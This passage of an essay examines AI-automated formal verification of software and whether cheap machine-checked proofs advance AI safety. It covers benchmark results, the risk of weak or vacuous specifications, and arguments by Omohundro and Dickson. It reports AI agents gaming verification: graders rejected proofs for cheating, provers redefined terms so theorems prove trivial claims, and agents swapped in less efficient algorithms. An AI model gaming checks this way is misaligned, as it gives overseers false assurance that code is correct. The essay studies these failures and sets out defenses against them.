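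These scores are already out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reuses 423 of the Lean tasks. With five attempts and no reasoning before it answered, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 percent, slightly more than the 22.5 percent GPT-5 solved in the original experiment. When GPT-5.4 could reason, search Lean's mathematical library and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3 percent within 10 calls to the model, for about 15 cents per task, and 95.0 percent within 50 calls.

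The 95 percent figure isn't comparable with the 27 percent for the full Lean set, because the 423 tasks exclude most of the Lean benchmark. The other tasks were left out largely because AI had written their specifications from informal documentation or ordinary Python code.

### Software of realistic size

Most vericoding tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Longer programs are harder to verify, and so are short ones when the proof has to account for the limits of real machines. For example, in ordinary arithmetic the average of two numbers is $(a+b)/2$ by definition. But a 32-bit unsigned integer in Rust can't exceed about 4.3 billion, so if $a$ and $b$ are both 3 billion, the program fails when it adds them, even though their average would fit. A proof about the Rust program has to rule out this overflow at every addition.

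Ganguly and colleagues built a test from such programs by having AI write Rust code, translating it into Lean and having another agent write statements about it. The system that nearly completed PutnamBench proved only 52.7 percent of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. (Some of the others may be false.)

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole software projects. They adapted 43 repositories to Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total, and asked agents to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects in the 90 minutes allowed. No agent completed any of ten projects. Incomplete projects are a problem because the code may violate a specification that has no proof.

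The agents mostly failed to find *invariants*, facts that stay true however long a program runs. The tank proof used the invariant that the level never passes 9 m. In a large project, many proofs need the same few invariants, so an agent that works on one specification at a time tends to get stuck.

Agents have done more with people directing them. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes the verification of xv6, a small teaching operating system. The two authors sent 6,058 prompts over 2,153 hours of agent work, or about one every 21 minutes. They spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions and also rented cloud computers. The project isn't directly comparable to the labor-intensive proof of seL4, because the kernels and theorems differ, but it does put kernel verification within the budget of a small research group.

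CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the original code specifies. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says that CompCert has been in development for roughly 20 years and that handwritten proofs are the main reason verified software is rare. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one expert, directing many agents at once, moved CompCert from another proof assistant into Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. But the agents worked from the finished specifications and proofs, so this is evidence that AI can rebuild a large proof, not that it could have produced the original.

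Dickson argued that more expert-level labor wouldn't change much. That now looks wrong for proofs about code, which experts knew how to write but didn't have time for. The argument may still be right for a sound model of the human body, because nobody knows how to build one and it is unclear what the extra workers would do.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that no number in the output may be larger than the next:

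$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n.$$

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is valid and very short. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that every number appear in the output as often as it does in the input.

With that requirement added, each list of numbers has exactly one correct output. But the specification doesn't limit running time, so the program could still find that output by trying every possible order, which for 20 numbers means up to 2.4 quintillion attempts. Ye and colleagues saw a milder version of this in five cases, where an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications.

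A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. If the author had written $<$ instead of $\le$, no program could sort the list 3, 3 and keep both numbers. Other specifications are *vacuous*, meaning that they hold whatever the program does. "If the water is above 7 m and below 5 m, the valve is closed" is true of every valve controller, because no water level meets both conditions.

The worst case is a specification that looks demanding but describes the wrong thing, as with the FrodoKEM routine that packed its bits incorrectly. Even a correct theorem can change its meaning if someone changes a definition. Lwin gives the example of Lean's term for the greatest element of a set, which normally means that a number belongs to the set and that nothing in the set is larger. If a prover redefines the term to mean only that the number belongs to the set, it can "prove" that 1 is the greatest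 element of {1, 2, 3} without changing the wording of the theorem.

AI systems try to get around the rules even when nobody has built them to be hostile. Of the specifications that the GPT-5.5 agent in *Vero* failed to complete, the grader had rejected about 14 percent for cheating. The standard defense is to set the theorem and its definitions before the prover starts and reject any changes. Ganguly and colleagues also have a separate agent write each statement, so that the prover can't choose an easy one. Neither measure helps if the original statement is wrong.

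### How often specifications are wrong

Researchers increasingly rely on *autoformalization*, the use of AI to translate ordinary language or mathematics into a formal language. Much of the vericoding benchmark came from autoformalization or from AI translation between formal languages. Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen solutions for each language and source, about 120 in all. They found that roughly 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations, even though an AI model had already compared the translations with their originals. So about a quarter of the machine-checked proofs in this sample established something other than what people had intended.

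This is a small sample from 2025, and it includes only solved tasks. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among solved tasks than in the benchmark as a whole. A high success rate can therefore be a sign of bad specifications. The researchers set aside one large group of Lean tasks because its specifications were weaker, and GPT-5 solved 38.0 percent of that group, about twice its rate on the main Lean set.

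People make these mistakes too. Ganguly and colleagues report that the company Harmonic proved 160 of the statements in Verina, a curated set of 189 vericoding tasks, and showed that 23 others were false. For each of the 23, either the program or the specification was wrong.

Some of these errors are easier to find when proofs are easy to produce. Ye and colleagues let an agent submit a proof that no program can meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another, and this exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. An engineer can also look for weak specifications by planting a bug in a program and trying to prove the program correct. If a sorting program that drops the last number still has a valid proof, the specification needs another condition. Ordinary tests also help, and *AxDafny* (2026) runs them on programs that have already passed verification. Dickson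 treated proving and specifying as separate jobs, and he seems to have missed that progress in proving would help with specifying.

But all these checks depend on someone who knows what the program is for. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't show that a specification is correct or complete, so people reviewed every specification.

Specification is easiest when an existing program can serve as the standard. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write a faster version of a program and prove that it is equivalent to the old one. Nobody has to specify the correct output, although the new version keeps any bugs in the old one. CompCert's theorem is similar, since the original code determines what the compiled program should do. This approach would work for replacing the software in a power station, but it won't work for proving an AI safe, because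 no older program does the same job and is safe by everyone's agreement.

### Have the floodgates opened?

These results concern competition problems, small routines, a compiler and a teaching kernel. None is a theorem about what a deployed AI system will do. The closest results about AI itself are the proofs about small networks and the partial proofs about GPT-2 small. No company appears to have published a machine-checked proof that a language model it has deployed, or an agent built on one, will avoid any serious harm.

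If "safety applications" means proofs about how AI behaves, the flood that Omohundro predicted has not begun. There has been more progress on infrastructure, which was his main concern. A verified kernel and compiler are the kind of components he wanted, and they now cost far less to produce. But the kernel, xv6, is a teaching system, so its proof doesn't protect any critical infrastructure. A verified version of the messaging app Signal would be a better test because people depend on it, but that project was still under way when Tegmark described it in November 2025. ARIA's cybersecurity work has no results yet.

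It is early to hold this against him, because proofs have been this cheap for about a year at most and engineers don't replace critical software that quickly. But if superhuman AI arrives by 2028 or 2029, as in the forecasts he and Goldhaber cited, even a few years' delay would matter a great deal.

The next few years will also test Omohundro's view that companies have done without proofs because they weren't worth the cost. If he is right, verified software should now spread, and his view will be hard to defend if most critical systems still have no proofs by the end of the decade. If it does spread but proofs about AI's effects on the world still don't appear, something other than cost was holding those proofs back, and Dickson will have much better evidence for his view than he had in 2024.

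Dickson's forecast has held up so far for major threats such as engineered viruses, which were his main concern. AI does now help with specifications, well before superintelligence, and agents drafted all 11,533 candidate statements in Ganguly and colleagues' test. But no specification in this work comes near to defining harm in the physical world. The useful results also look much like existing verification, as he predicted.

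Cheap proofs weaken Hatfield-Dodds's case for doing threat modeling instead of proofs, because a team can do both when a proof costs a few dollars. But the people who would do the threat modeling still have to spend time writing the specification and reading it carefully, which limits the saving.
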